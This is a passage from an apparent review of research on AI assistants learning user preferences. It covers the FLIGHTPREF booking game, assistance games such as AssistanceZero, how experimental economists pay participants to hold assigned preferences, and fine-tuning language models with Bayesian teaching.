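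One clue missing from the model is how much the assistant will have to do alone. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, had 99 people act as guides for tourists picking mushrooms. The guides knew what each colour and pattern was worth. For each tourist, they chose from a menu one message that either named a mushroom to pick or gave the value of a feature, such as spots. The guides mostly named a mushroom when the tourist was visiting only the patch on the screen, but mostly gave a feature's value when the tourist would go on to patches the guides could not see.

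If FLIGHTPREF's users behaved in the same way, a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.5 would be too high in the first round and too low in the last, because the first message can help in five more rounds, while a message in the last round only has to identify a flight. Sumers and colleagues tested a listener that inferred from each message how far ahead the guide was planning. Its conclusions were worth 0.94 points per future mushroom, compared with 0.83 and 0.91 for two listeners that assumed a fixed number of visits. It also did slightly better than a listener that was given the true number (0.93), because the guides did not follow the theory exactly.

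### How far to trust the flight results

The finding that wording reveals more than choices is weaker than it looks, because FLIGHTPREF's users never clicked on a flight. The model had to guess the choice from the message and often guessed wrong. When Lin and colleagues skipped the updates where it guessed wrong, the full model's lead over wording alone after six messages grew from about two points to six. They note that a booking site could let the user click on the flight. Real booking sites do this, so choices would probably be more useful there than in the game.

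Another problem is that Lin and colleagues tested the models on the 91 highest-scoring games, about one in nine, because those players had communicated most effectively. The models could well be less accurate on games between ordinary pairs of players. High scores may also reflect simple preferences, since a user who hates one airline and cares about little else is easier to satisfy than one with eight moderate preferences.

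This selection also left few long exchanges, because an assistant that scores well rarely needs help. Fewer than 25 cases had five messages, and fewer than 25 had six. The evidence that choices help later therefore comes from few cases, in which the assistant needed a message in nearly every round.

FLIGHTPREF also provides no human score to compare with the 59.1%. The human assistants had only the next set of three flights to choose from and could ask for help when unsure, whereas the models had to choose in 1,000 new sets. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) does report human scores for a later version of the task. People playing the assistant improved from 39% to 47% over five rounds, but they had only the user's choices to learn from, not messages.

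Another limitation is that the models read old conversations instead of taking part in new ones, so they could not ask for help or make mistakes for the user to correct. An earlier experiment, in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020), suggests that this matters. It paired 104 teachers with 104 learners. In each of ten levels, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes. Only the teacher could see what the shapes were worth, and afterwards the teacher commented by chat.

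Sumers and colleagues then replaced the human learner with three programs. The programs first learned from the recorded chats and then from live conversations with 148 new participants.

| Learner | Score with recorded chats | Score with live teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 25.3% | 35.0% |
| Literal program | 30.6% | 34.7% |
| Program that also read between the lines | 38.2% | 42.8% |
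| Human | – | 44.3% |

The scores are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over the ten levels. All three programs scored higher with live teachers than with recorded teaching. The overall difference was not statistically significant, but programs with live teachers improved significantly more from level to level. Sumers and colleagues attribute this to teachers responding to what the learner had just done. FLIGHTPREF's models might therefore also do better with live users than with transcripts.

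The best program used the same kind of reasoning as the flight model. It treated a bare mention such as "pink circles" as praise, and features the teacher did not mention as not worth pursuing. It came within 1.5 points of the human learners, though each side had an advantage. The humans saw their scores after each level, which gave them extra information about what the shapes were worth. But they also had to steer the robot against the clock, while the programs only had to select the route they rated highest.

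### Building a house with a silent assistant

FLIGHTPREF's assistant reads the user's words but never sees the user make a choice. Laidlaw and colleagues studied nearly the opposite case, in which an assistant helps someone build a house in Minecraft by watching what they do. Only the user can see a transparent outline of the finished house, and the two cannot talk. Both gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

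The building area measures only 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, but there are about $10^{400}$ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The assistant therefore cannot list every possibility and update its probability, as one could in the example with three possible travellers. Instead, it uses a neural network to estimate how likely each type of block is to belong at each position in the grid.

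The training method, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. AlphaZero chooses a move by simulating what might follow, which requires knowing the rules and the score. In an assistance game, the score and what happens next both depend on the house the user is building. AssistanceZero's network learns to predict the house and the user's next action, and the assistant uses these predictions in its simulations.

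A standard reinforcement learning method that had to learn to predict and act at the same time built only about 7% of the house, even after extensive tuning, compared with 27% for AssistanceZero. Most of its early placements were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build very little.

Both methods need far more practice than human partners could provide, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistants with simulated builders. They recorded five people over 18 building sessions and compared several ways of imitating them. Programs that planned the most efficient construction were too fast, completing at least 96% of the house in five minutes, while people completed 42%. The best program that only copied the recordings was too slow, at 17%. A program that combined copying with planning reached 44%, and Laidlaw and colleagues used it to train the assistant for their human study.

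Sixteen people took part in that study. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then in four conditions:

- alone
- with the AssistanceZero assistant
- with an assistant trained by imitation
- with an expert human player

The imitation assistant first learned to predict what simulated builders would do, then learned from recordings of a human assistant, much as developers train chatbots on text and then on example answers. Laidlaw and colleagues balanced the order of the conditions because people get faster at building a house they have built before. They did not tell participants which assistant they were working with or whether the assistants differed.

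Participants rated the human assistant's helpfulness at 4.0 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the imitation assistant's at 1.7. They needed to place and remove significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections, as in the earlier example of the walls built too tall.

The imitation assistant's low rating is weaker evidence against imitation in general, because the assistant had only nine recorded sessions with a human assistant to learn from. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of training settings for it, so a lack of tuning is unlikely to explain the rating.

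Laidlaw and colleagues describe AssistanceZero both as "nearly as helpful" as the expert and as leaving a "sizeable gap". The second description seems fairer, because the 90% confidence intervals for the two ratings (2.7 to 3.5 and 3.5 to 4.5) share only the value 3.5. The human rating comes from a single experienced player, so it does not show how helpful a typical person would be. That player also could not ask questions such as "How tall are the walls?", and would probably have had a larger lead if allowed to.

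The two experiments also differ in what the assistant learns. A FLIGHTPREF assistant learns preferences that apply to new sets of flights. The Minecraft assistant learns the plan of one house, and the next participant has a different plan. AssistanceZero shows that an assistant can infer a complicated goal from actions alone, but the study did not test whether it can remember a user's tastes from one task to the next.

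### The case for and against human partners

Human partners are the best source of realistic messages. A researcher would probably not script a user who asks for long stopovers "so i can rest or sightsee", as one FLIGHTPREF player did. Partners also adapt to each other, which a fixed set of messages can't capture.

Psychologists study this adaptation with repeated reference games, in which one player repeatedly describes the same set of pictures so that a partner can pick them out. *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (2019) recounts a classic example in which "upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" was eventually shortened to "martini". Descriptions shorten only as far as the partner shows signs of understanding, so practice alone does not explain the change. *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025) likewise found that pairs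 improved specifically on pictures they had discussed together, not on any picture that came up late in the session. A traveller and a long-serving assistant may adapt in the same way, until the traveller can book a flight by asking for "the usual".

This adaptation makes the conversations harder to use for testing an AI system. FLIGHTPREF's pairs stayed together for six games. The preferences changed each game, but a short message in the sixth could depend on an understanding from the first, which a model that reads one game at a time would miss. According to *From partners to populations* (2021), conventions formed with one partner do not necessarily carry over to another. People may also develop less shorthand with a language model than with a person. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) found that extra training on human conversations significantly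 improved models' ability to form such conventions.

The partner's skill also complicates these experiments. In the robot game, some learners ignored their teachers, who became frustrated, and some teachers misunderstood the task or sent irrelevant messages. Sumers and colleagues kept these pairs in the data because real conversations have the same problems. This is reasonable for collecting language, but it means the human score of 44.3% measures attention as well as the ability to infer preferences, so a program that beats it may just be more attentive. In FLIGHTPREF, a low score could likewise result from a vague user or a careless assistant.

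Experimenters also have difficulty telling which partner is improving, because both learn at the same time. An assistant may book better flights in round five because it has learned the user's tastes or because the user has learned to describe flights more clearly. In the robot game, teachers at first mostly explained what the shapes were worth, then turned to simple praise and criticism as the learners improved. The theory of assistance games offers limited help. The guarantee from Ananthakrishnan and colleagues holds for any assistant learning rule whose average regret shrinks to zero, but it also requires the user to follow a particular algorithm, and experimenters can't make people do that.

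Simulated users avoid this problem because experimenters can keep them the same for every assistant. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), which extends assistance games to conversations, tests its assistant with simulated users. The assistant's model of the user differs from the simulator to make the test more realistic.

Experimenters can also separate some of these effects while still using human partners. Laidlaw and colleagues had the same people work with every assistant, and Sumers and colleagues gave the same recorded messages to several learners. Another method, from reference games, is to replace the listener with a newcomer partway through. In a flight-booking game, a new assistant could take over after the third round and read all the earlier messages. If the newcomer booked as well as the original assistant would have, the messages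 must have contained most of what the original assistant had learned. If the newcomer did worse, some of that knowledge probably came from the original pair's shared history.

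## Invented preferences and payment

FLIGHTPREF's users acted on weights that Lin and colleagues had made up, rather than on their own preferences, because real preferences are hard to check. If an assistant concludes that a real traveller would pay $25 to avoid an hour's layover, experimenters can compare this only with what the traveller says or does, and either may mislead them. If they choose the weights themselves, they know exactly how far off the estimate is and which flight is best in any set of options.

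Invented preferences also let experimenters give the same weights to a hundred people, or give one person new weights every few minutes. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) gives further reasons for studying made-up fruits instead of real food: people get full, they start with different amounts of experience, and how much they like one food can depend on what they have to eat with it. Other experimenters have assigned writers an audience, or asked participants to keep an adopted preference over several sessions.

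Participants have no reason of their own to care about an invented preference, so economists usually pay them according to how well their choices satisfy it.

### Induced value theory

Vernon Smith worked out when this kind of payment should succeed. Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, assumes that the decisions of "suitably motivated" people in a laboratory can help develop and test theories of the wider economy. Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, restates this theory as a short list of precepts. The main one, nonsatiation, is that people given an effortless choice between two options that differ only in how much money they bring always take the one that brings more.

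Suppose an experimenter pays a participant $V(x)$ dollars for choosing flight $x$. The experimenter does not know how much the participant values money, which we can write as a function $U$. If more money is always better, then

$$U(V(x)) > U(V(y)) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad V(x) > V(y)$$

The participant should therefore rank the flights as $V$ does, whether an extra dollar matters to them a lot or a little. The same is true of trade-offs between features. If $V$ depends on cheapness $c$ and directness $d$, the rate at which the participant would give up cheapness for directness is

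$$\frac{U'(V)\,V_d}{U'(V)\,V_c} = \frac{V_d}{V_c}$$

where $V_c$ and $V_d$ are the rates at which the payment rises with cheapness and directness. The unknown $U'$ cancels out, so the experimenter controls the trade-off completely. This works only when the participant knows what each choice will pay. If the choice is a gamble, $U$ does not cancel, and cautious people may choose differently from bold ones.

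Smith points out that value is also created this way outside laboratories. Shares, bonds and banknotes are worth something only because of what their holders can claim in return. The comparison suggests that participants must have a right to the money and that the amount must depend on what they choose. Economists call this condition salience, and a flat fee for taking part does not meet it.

The pay also has to outweigh the effort of thinking and the boredom of the task. Smith recommends making rewards large relative to the complexity of the decision, and paid traders in his market experiments a small commission on each deal. People may also care about what others earn, out of fairness or envy, so experimenters usually tell each participant only their own payoffs. Healy's university course slides, *ExpEcon Methods*, list these two conditions under the names Smith gave them in 1982, dominance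 and privacy.

Smith accepts that unpaid role-playing can motivate participants in the same direction as money would, if they enjoy earning pretend profits and enjoy larger ones more. But he expects its results to depend more on the experimenter, the group of participants and the difficulty of the task than those of paid experiments.

Smith's last precept, parallelism, is that laboratory findings apply elsewhere if the relevant conditions are similar. He treats this as a claim for researchers to test in the field, so paying participants does not by itself make an experiment realistic.

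### How well people follow an assigned preference

Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Choice under Oaths*, tested whether payment makes people follow an assigned preference over objects with several features. Students at the University of Aberdeen made nine choices, and in each they could buy one of two tokens or neither. The experimenters told them how much each size, colour and shape was worth. A small yellow square, for example, was worth £8 and a large blue triangle £9. If the square cost £2 and the triangle £4, the square was the better buy, with a profit of £6 against £5.

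One group received a flat £12 and imagined that their earnings depended on their choices. They picked the most profitable option 56.3% of the time. A second group actually earned the profit from one of their nine choices, drawn at random, and picked the most profitable option 59.9% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, although the paid group took longer (a median of 197 seconds in total, compared with 157). Adding an on-screen calculator to the payment raised the figure to 64.9%, which was significantly higher than for the unpaid group without a calculator.

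An unpaid group that signed an oath to "tell the truth and always provide honest answers" did much better than any of these, picking the best option 78.3% of the time. Oaths to do the task conscientiously or to fulfil one's duties had much smaller effects (63.7% and 61.6%), even though they slowed people down about as much. Jacquemet and colleagues conclude that the commitment to honesty made the difference, not extra effort. It is still unclear why a promise not to lie would improve people's arithmetic. The oath may have led participants to treat the assigned values as the truth they had to report, instead of choosing partly by their own taste in shapes and colours.

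The groups were small (47 unpaid and 54 paid participants), so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of payment. But even with payment and a calculator, participants failed to choose the best option about a third of the time. An assistant learning from such choices would often see ones that did not follow the assigned weights. The softmax rule allows for occasional mistakes, but it would not correct for a participant who consistently ignored one feature.

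Payment may help with that problem. *External validity of inferred attribute non‐attendance* (2026) compares real and hypothetical payoffs in a laboratory experiment about emissions permits. A statistical analysis found signs that participants with hypothetical payoffs ignored two of the four features of each choice, but no such signs with real payoffs. If FLIGHTPREF's users had ignored arrival times, an assistant could have learned their behaviour perfectly and still got the assigned weights wrong.

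Lin and colleagues found that users mostly described the flight that was best under their weights, so the problem was probably less serious in FLIGHTPREF than in the token experiment.

### Discovering an assigned preference

FLIGHTPREF's users could see their weights from the start of each game, but participants in a study by Delaney and colleagues had to discover an assigned preference by experience. The researchers recruited 646 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to buy bread and ten fictional fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. Participants had three or six units to spend in each round, and every item cost one unit. Bread was always available and worth 65 points. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points and appeared in a quarter or half of the rounds.

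Participants began with a guess at each fruit's value, which could be wrong by up to 25 points in some groups and 49 in others. Once they bought one unit of a fruit, the software showed its true value from then on. They earned $1 for every 1,000 points, or $4.80 on average, plus 50 cents for a questionnaire.

| | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Tried every good | 15.9% | 50.2% |
| Tried every good worth more than bread | 25.9% | 57.9% |
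| Share of the best possible earnings in the last round | 90.7% | 95.4% |

It makes sense not to try everything. Buying a fruit with a guessed value of 50 instead of a loaf worth 65 is likely to cost 15 points, or 1.5 cents, and the information is useful only if the fruit turns out well and appears again. But in the longer version, 42% of participants finished with at least one fruit untried that was better than bread. Most had stopped looking by then, with three quarters buying nothing new in the last five rounds.

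By round 20, participants also undervalued the fruits they had not tried by an average of 15 points. Their starting guesses were about right on average, but they tried the fruits they overrated and corrected those guesses, while they left the fruits they underrated alone.

An assistant watching these participants could easily mistake their habits for settled preferences. If a traveller has flown only with Delta for years, the assistant can infer that they expect to like Delta more than JetBlue, but not that they would like it more after trying both. Chan and colleagues modelled this situation with simulated users in their assistive bandit. Delaney and colleagues' experiment adds evidence from real people, although their task was easier than learning about airlines because one purchase revealed a fruit's exact value, while one delayed flight reveals little about an airline.

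Participants made some mistakes even when they had enough information to choose better. In 21% of choices, they bought something whose value they knew even though they knew something better was available. Most of these errors cost fewer than ten points, or less than a cent, so the pay may have been too low to make them worth avoiding.

### What FLIGHTPREF's invented preferences leave out

In their instructions to FLIGHTPREF's players, Lin and colleagues called the customer's preferences "fake" and told the customer to "pretend that these are the kinds of flights you actually like". They drew each of the eight weights independently from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, with all five values equally likely. As a result, two users in five liked cheap flights, two in five liked expensive ones and the rest did not care about price. One user told the assistant that "paying more is important".

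Inventing preferences this way removes much of what a travel agent knows before meeting a client. Most real travellers prefer a lower fare, other things equal, and an agent who knows this will interpret their choices differently. Suppose a user picks an expensive nonstop over a cheap flight with a connection. Someone who likes expensive flights would do this 80% of the time, and someone who likes cheap flights would do it 30% of the time, because they sometimes care more about avoiding the connection. If the assistant considered both kinds of user equally likely beforehand, it would now put the probability that this user likes expensive flights at 0.73. If it knew that only one traveller in twenty likes expensive flights, it would put the probability at 0.12, and the better explanation would be that the user dislikes connections.

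Real tastes also tend to be correlated. A traveller who hates connections probably dislikes long layovers too, so an agent who learns one can guess the other. In FLIGHTPREF, the assistant can't infer any other weight from a user's weight on stops, so it has to learn all eight separately.

An assistant that always booked the cheapest flight might satisfy many real travellers without learning anything about them, but in FLIGHTPREF it would do no better than chance on average, so any accuracy above a third has to come from what the user communicated. But the game also exaggerates how much an assistant needs to learn from each user, so it probably underestimates how well the same method would do with real travellers and a sensible prior.

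Invented preferences may also put human assistants at a disadvantage. Lin and colleagues' model started from a uniform prior, which exactly matched how they drew the weights. A person playing the assistant may have found it hard to forget that people usually like cheap flights, even after reading that the preferences were fake.

Pretending also affects what users say. The player who wanted long stopovers to rest or sightsee had to make up that reason. A real traveller's reason often helps an assistant predict their other preferences. For example, someone who wants long stopovers because of a bad back may also want an aisle seat. A made-up reason has no further preferences behind it, so an assistant would gain nothing from making such inferences in FLIGHTPREF.

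Lin and colleagues suggest that future work should study how people communicate their real preferences, and give the model a natural prior, such as that people tend to prefer cheaper flights. With real preferences, however, experimenters would no longer know the right answer. A compromise would be to draw invented weights from a distribution based on real bookings. The weights would then reflect common tastes and how they correlate, and experimenters could still check the model's answers against them, though participants would still be pretending.

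### When to book and when to ask

FLIGHTPREF's players earned $4 for half an hour's work, plus a bonus of $0.20 for every 25 points. A correct booking earned 25 points (20 cents), a wrong one lost 100 (80 cents), and asking for help lost 20 (16 cents). If the assistant thinks its favourite flight is the right one with probability $p$, then in a single round booking is better than asking when

$$25p - 100(1-p) > -20$$

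This simplifies to $125p > 80$, so the assistant should book only if it is more than 64% confident. A random guess among three flights loses about 58 points on average, which is much worse than asking. Between 64% and 80% confidence, booking still loses points on average, but fewer than asking does.

The calculation treats −20 as the assistant's whole score for a round in which it asks. If the assistant could also earn 25 points for booking correctly after asking, the round would be worth up to 5 points, and the threshold would rise to as much as 84%.

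Later rounds raise the threshold too, because a message from the user can help with future bookings. The user also writes a message after a wrong booking, so the assistant goes without one only when it books correctly. Let $d$ be the number of points that a message would add in later rounds, beyond what the assistant gains from learning that its booking was right. A correct booking gives up this benefit, so the assistant should book when

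$$(25-d)p - 100(1-p) > -20, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{80}{125-d}$$

For example, suppose that each message makes the assistant five percentage points more likely to book correctly in every later round, and that it books in all of them without asking. Five percentage points are worth 6.25 points per round, which gives these thresholds:

| Round | Later rounds | Future value of a message ($d$) | Confidence needed to book |
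|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 25 | 80% |
| 3 | 3 | 18.75 | 75% |
| 4 | 2 | 12.5 | 71% |
| 5 | 1 | 6.25 | 67% |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 64% |

An assistant following this rule would ask more often early in the game and take more chances towards the end. Human players probably did not calculate so carefully. Cautious players may also have asked more often than such an assistant would, since booking is a gamble while the cost of asking is certain.

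The size of the penalties affects how much the players talk. If a wrong booking had lost 200 points instead of 100, the threshold in the last round would have been 80%, and assistants would probably have asked for more messages. In real life, the gap between the penalty for a wrong booking and the penalty for asking is usually far greater. If a wrong ticket costs $200 to change and answering a question takes a dollar's worth of the user's time, an assistant should book without asking only when it is more than 99.5% sure. The share of rounds in which FLIGHTPREF's assistants managed without asking is therefore a poor guide to how often a real assistant should book without asking.

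### Why shared pay encourages teaching

Because the players shared their points, the user had a reason to help the assistant with later flights. Adding "because it has no stops" to "I like the flight that is $64" took a few more seconds and could let the assistant book without help next time. Each time the added explanation led to a correct booking instead of a request for help, the score was 45 points higher, worth 36 cents. A worker needed almost three minutes to earn that much at the base rate of pay, so the explanation was worth a few seconds of typing. Users would have gained nothing from adding it if they had earned points only for the current flight.

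Sharing the score also deals with Smith's worry about fairness and envy, because a player who helps their partner earns as much from it as the partner does. But a careful user can lose 80 cents through a partner's careless guess, and may stop trying. If the $4 was guaranteed, the penalties also stopped mattering to any pair with a negative score, because they had no bonus left to lose and a wild guess was no worse for them than asking for help.

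Besides the payment, the instructions' story about training a new assistant encouraged users to teach. Some users may have described their general tastes because of this story, and would have done so even for a flat fee.

### Real and hypothetical stakes

Economists have often compared real payment with hypothetical payment, and the results depend on what they measure. *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (Fitzgerald, 2026) describes a 1999 review in which hypothetical stakes changed the typical result in 26 of 36 studies. The effects are especially large when researchers ask people what they would pay for public goods such as environmental services. Estimates of the overstatement range from 35% to 200%. But several recent studies found no significant difference in average patience, willingness to take risks or scores on reasoning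 problems.

Older studies also mostly found that real stakes made behaviour less erratic. But when Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games*, asked 1,195 people online to divide money between themselves and someone else, answers varied less when the money was hypothetical. The researchers had expected the opposite.

The evidence for real payment is stronger where the task requires effort. *Real incentives really matter* (Drobner, Goerg and Kopsacheilis, 2026) found that people worked only modestly harder when offered hypothetical pay than when such pay was not mentioned. Real pay had a much larger effect than even enormous hypothetical sums. This seems relevant to FLIGHTPREF, because working out a trade-off and explaining it clearly takes more effort than stating a preference between two prizes.

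Fitzgerald argues that even a study that finds no difference in averages does not justify dropping real stakes from an experiment that compares treatments. Suppose that experimenters test two assistants, A and B, with paid and unpaid users. With paid users, A books correctly 50% of the time and B 60%. With unpaid users, both score 55%. The average is 55% in either case, so payment appears not to matter, but B's ten-point advantage has disappeared. In Fitzgerald's notation, the outcome is

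$$Y = \alpha + \beta_1 D + \beta_2 S + \beta_3 (D \times S)$$

where $D$ is 1 for assistant B and $S$ is 1 for hypothetical stakes. If half the users have each assistant, comparing the averages measures $\beta_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta_3$, which is $5 - 5 = 0$ in this example. The change in B's advantage is $\beta_3$, which is −10. To measure it, experimenters have to vary both the assistant and the stakes. Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments that had varied both the stakes and another treatment, and found that the two measures sometimes even had opposite signs.

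### Pay in studies of people and AI

Researchers who study people working with AI rarely investigate how paying participants affects the results. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with help from an AI system. In 52 studies, the researchers mentioned a bonus, usually for accuracy. They mostly set the amounts by rule of thumb and rarely explained how they had chosen a bonus. They used incentives for a stated purpose in 36 studies, mostly to make the experiment more realistic, but discussed how the incentives might have affected the results in only 12. Eight papers did not mention incentives at all.

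A few of the studies deliberately varied the rewards. One found that rewards affected how much people over-relied on the AI system, while another found that the amount at stake did not change how much people trusted a model. Kaur and colleagues note that these studies used different tasks and measured different things, so they do not establish a general rule.

The participants in these studies were mostly using an AI system's advice, not teaching it what they liked, so the review offers only indirect evidence about preference learning. The effect of FLIGHTPREF's bonus cannot be isolated because every pair played under the same pay rule. The bonus could plausibly have led users to write more informative messages. Drobner and colleagues found that real pay increases effort, and the mushroom guides in Sumers and colleagues' experiment described general values more often when their listeners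 had further choices to make. But the token experiment casts some doubt on this, since payment made people slower without making them significantly more accurate. An experiment could test the bonus's effect by paying some users only for the current booking and others for later ones too, then comparing how much assistants learn from their messages.

Payment would be harder to arrange if researchers followed Lin and colleagues' suggestion and studied real preferences. Only the user would know which flight was right, and a user who earned 20 cents for each correct booking could approve whatever the assistant picked. Researchers could instead let participants keep what they choose, so that approving the wrong option leaves them with something they like less. They could also pay participants according to what an AI agent later chooses for them, which gives participants a reason to make sure it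 has learned their preferences.

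## How language models update on a user's choices

FLIGHTPREF's assistants learned from what users wrote, but an assistant built into a booking site may see only which flights its user takes. Qiu and colleagues adapted the game to test whether language models can learn from choices alone. Other researchers have since reused the task and the models Qiu and colleagues trained.

### The choice-only flight task

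A language model plays the assistant and a short program plays the user. In each of five rounds, the model sees the departure time, duration, number of stops and price of three flights and recommends one. It then learns which flight the user chose, but the user never describes a preference. The program gives each of the four features a weight and always picks the flight with the highest score. Each weight takes one of the same five values as in the original game, which makes 624 possible users, excluding the one with no preferences. After each round, Qiu and colleagues measured the model's held-out accuracy on 100 new sets of three flights, without telling it whether it was right.

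They compared the models with a program called the Bayesian Assistant, which starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely. After each choice, it discards every user who would have picked a different flight. It then averages the weights of the remaining users and recommends the flight that scores best on that average. This is Bayes' rule for a user who never makes a mistake, which is equivalent to a softmax choice rule with an infinite $\beta$. The program was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

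The eight language models, from 2024 and 2025, were Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, and a smaller and a larger version each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. Most hardly improved after the first round. The smaller Gemma, Llama and Qwen models scored 36% or 37% after one round and 37% or 38% after five. Random guessing would score 33%. GPT-4.1 Mini finished at 42% and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 51%. Playing 30 rounds instead of five did not help Gemma.

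The 720 people who played the assistant finished between those two models, at 47%, and improved significantly over the rounds. They often relied on simple rules. One simulated user cared mostly about leaving early, but the first two flights it took were also the cheapest available. In the third round, 60% of participants recommended the cheapest flight again, a $280 departure at 10 p.m., but the user took a $370 flight at 6 a.m. Their guess was reasonable, since a preference for low fares explained both earlier choices. Other combinations of preferences also explained those choices, and the Bayesian Assistant retains all such combinations as possibilities.

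A model can recommend the wrong flight because it has misjudged the user's preferences, or because it has judged them correctly but failed to apply them. To tell these apart, Qiu and colleagues asked the models questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" and calculated the best flight from the answers. The calculated recommendations were right more often than the models' own (48% against 37% for the smaller Gemma, and 57% against 51% for Gemini). When they gave Gemma the Bayesian Assistant's conclusions about the user, its own recommendations were still right only 38% of the time. Gemma therefore had trouble both inferring preferences and using them. Telling it to think step by step did not improve its recommendations.

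### Learning from educated guesses

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned the three smaller models by continuing their training on 6,240 transcripts of five-round games, ten for each possible user. In "oracle teaching", the assistant in the transcripts always recommends the flight the user goes on to choose. In "Bayesian teaching", the Bayesian Assistant makes the recommendations, and many of its early ones are wrong.

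The table gives held-out accuracy after the first and fifth rounds.

| Model | Untrained | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

A model learns more from the Bayesian Assistant, which is sometimes wrong, than from an oracle that always gives the correct answer. One likely reason is that the correct answer depends on user preferences that the model can't observe. Suppose one user cares about price and another about time, and both first choose a flight that is cheap and early. In the next round, they choose between a cheap evening flight and an expensive morning one. Their correct answers differ, so oracle teaching trains the model to make different recommendations from the same evidence. The Bayesian Assistant recommends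 the same flight to both users because their earlier choices were the same.

These contradictions may be only part of the explanation. A large enough set of transcripts would in principle average them out, but Qiu and colleagues saw no significant gain from adding examples. Their own hypothesis is that a model learns from the Bayesian Assistant's best guesses to stay uncertain while there is little evidence.

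The researchers also tested whether random mistakes would teach Gemma as well as the Bayesian Assistant's mistakes did. In one version of oracle teaching, they replaced 40% of the correct recommendations with random wrong ones, roughly matching the Bayesian Assistant's error rate. Gemma then reached only 45% accuracy. The teacher's prior mattered less. Gemma still reached 66% when the teacher started from a prior opposed to Gemma's own expectations, such as one favouring expensive flights.

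In another variation, Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma only to state the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of the user's preferences, without any recommendations. Flights calculated from Gemma's statements were right 79% of the time, but the flights it recommended itself were right only 55% of the time. Training on both estimates and recommendations raised the accuracy of its own recommendations to 78%, close to the Bayesian Assistant's 81%. A developer can therefore get good recommendations by training a model to make them, or by using ordinary code to calculate them from the preferences that the model states.

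### Hotels, shops and real travellers

The trained models did better than untrained ones on tasks they had never seen. In a hotel version of the game, with features such as price and distance to downtown, Gemma scored 37% without training, 53% after oracle teaching and 66% after Bayesian teaching. The hotel game has the same structure as the flight game, so this is a fairly easy test of transfer.

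A shopping task with descriptions of real products was a harder test. Users had goals such as finding a machine-washable shirt in size XL, and the range of possible preferences was too large for a Bayesian Assistant. Gemma scored 54% without training. After training on flights, it scored 61% with oracle teaching and 73% with Bayesian teaching. Training directly on shopping data raised the score to 84%, so Bayesian teaching on flights produced about two-thirds of the gain from direct training. For Qwen, the difference between the two kinds of teaching was not significant (66% and 69%).

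Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to play the user. Participants first rated their own preferences for the four features, then chose a flight from each of five sets, with instructions to stay consistent with their ratings.

With these users, the untrained models did well from the start but did not improve over the rounds. Most participants preferred cheap flights, so a model could often be right without learning anything about the individual. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) write in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that untrained models often fall back on simple rules such as "assuming everyone wants the cheapest option". When Qiu and colleagues limited the simulated users to preferences that participants had stated, untrained Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to about 60%. Untrained Gemma did worse the further a user's tastes were from its expectations, so it would still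 serve an unusual traveller poorly.

With human users, models trained with Bayesian teaching improved over the rounds and always beat those trained with oracle teaching, but they beat the untrained models only in some model families. Every assistant did worse than it had with simulated users, because people's choices matched their own ratings only 60% of the time.

The models with Bayesian teaching also beat the Bayesian Assistant with human users. Qiu and colleagues conclude that language models handle noisy choices better than symbolic programs do. But their symbolic program was easy to beat because it assumes that users never make mistakes. If a traveller who likes short flights picks a long one by accident even once, the Bayesian Assistant permanently rules out that traveller's true preferences. A version with the softmax rule would allow for mistakes and might well have done better.

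### Bayesian choices and Bayesian beliefs

A model could imitate the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations without tracking what the user wants. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* investigated this possibility by examining the internals of the models that Qiu and colleagues trained, mainly Gemma 2 9B.

Gemma agreed with the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation 84% of the time after Bayesian teaching and 69% after oracle teaching. The researchers then trained linear probes, simple formulas for reading information out of a model's internal activity, on both versions of Gemma. From the middle layers onwards, the probes recovered approximate probabilities for the user's preferences. These were closer to the Bayesian Assistant's probabilities after Bayesian teaching than after oracle teaching.

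A probe can find information that a model never uses, so the researchers also changed Gemma's internal activity. They averaged the activity from games in which the user clearly had a particular preference, such as for low prices, and blended this average into the activity during a different game. If Gemma's recommendations depend on its internal estimate of the user, the recommendation should change when the new preference implies a different flight and otherwise stay the same. With both kinds of case weighted equally, the recommendation matched this prediction 77% of the time after Bayesian teaching and 52%, close to chance, after oracle teaching.

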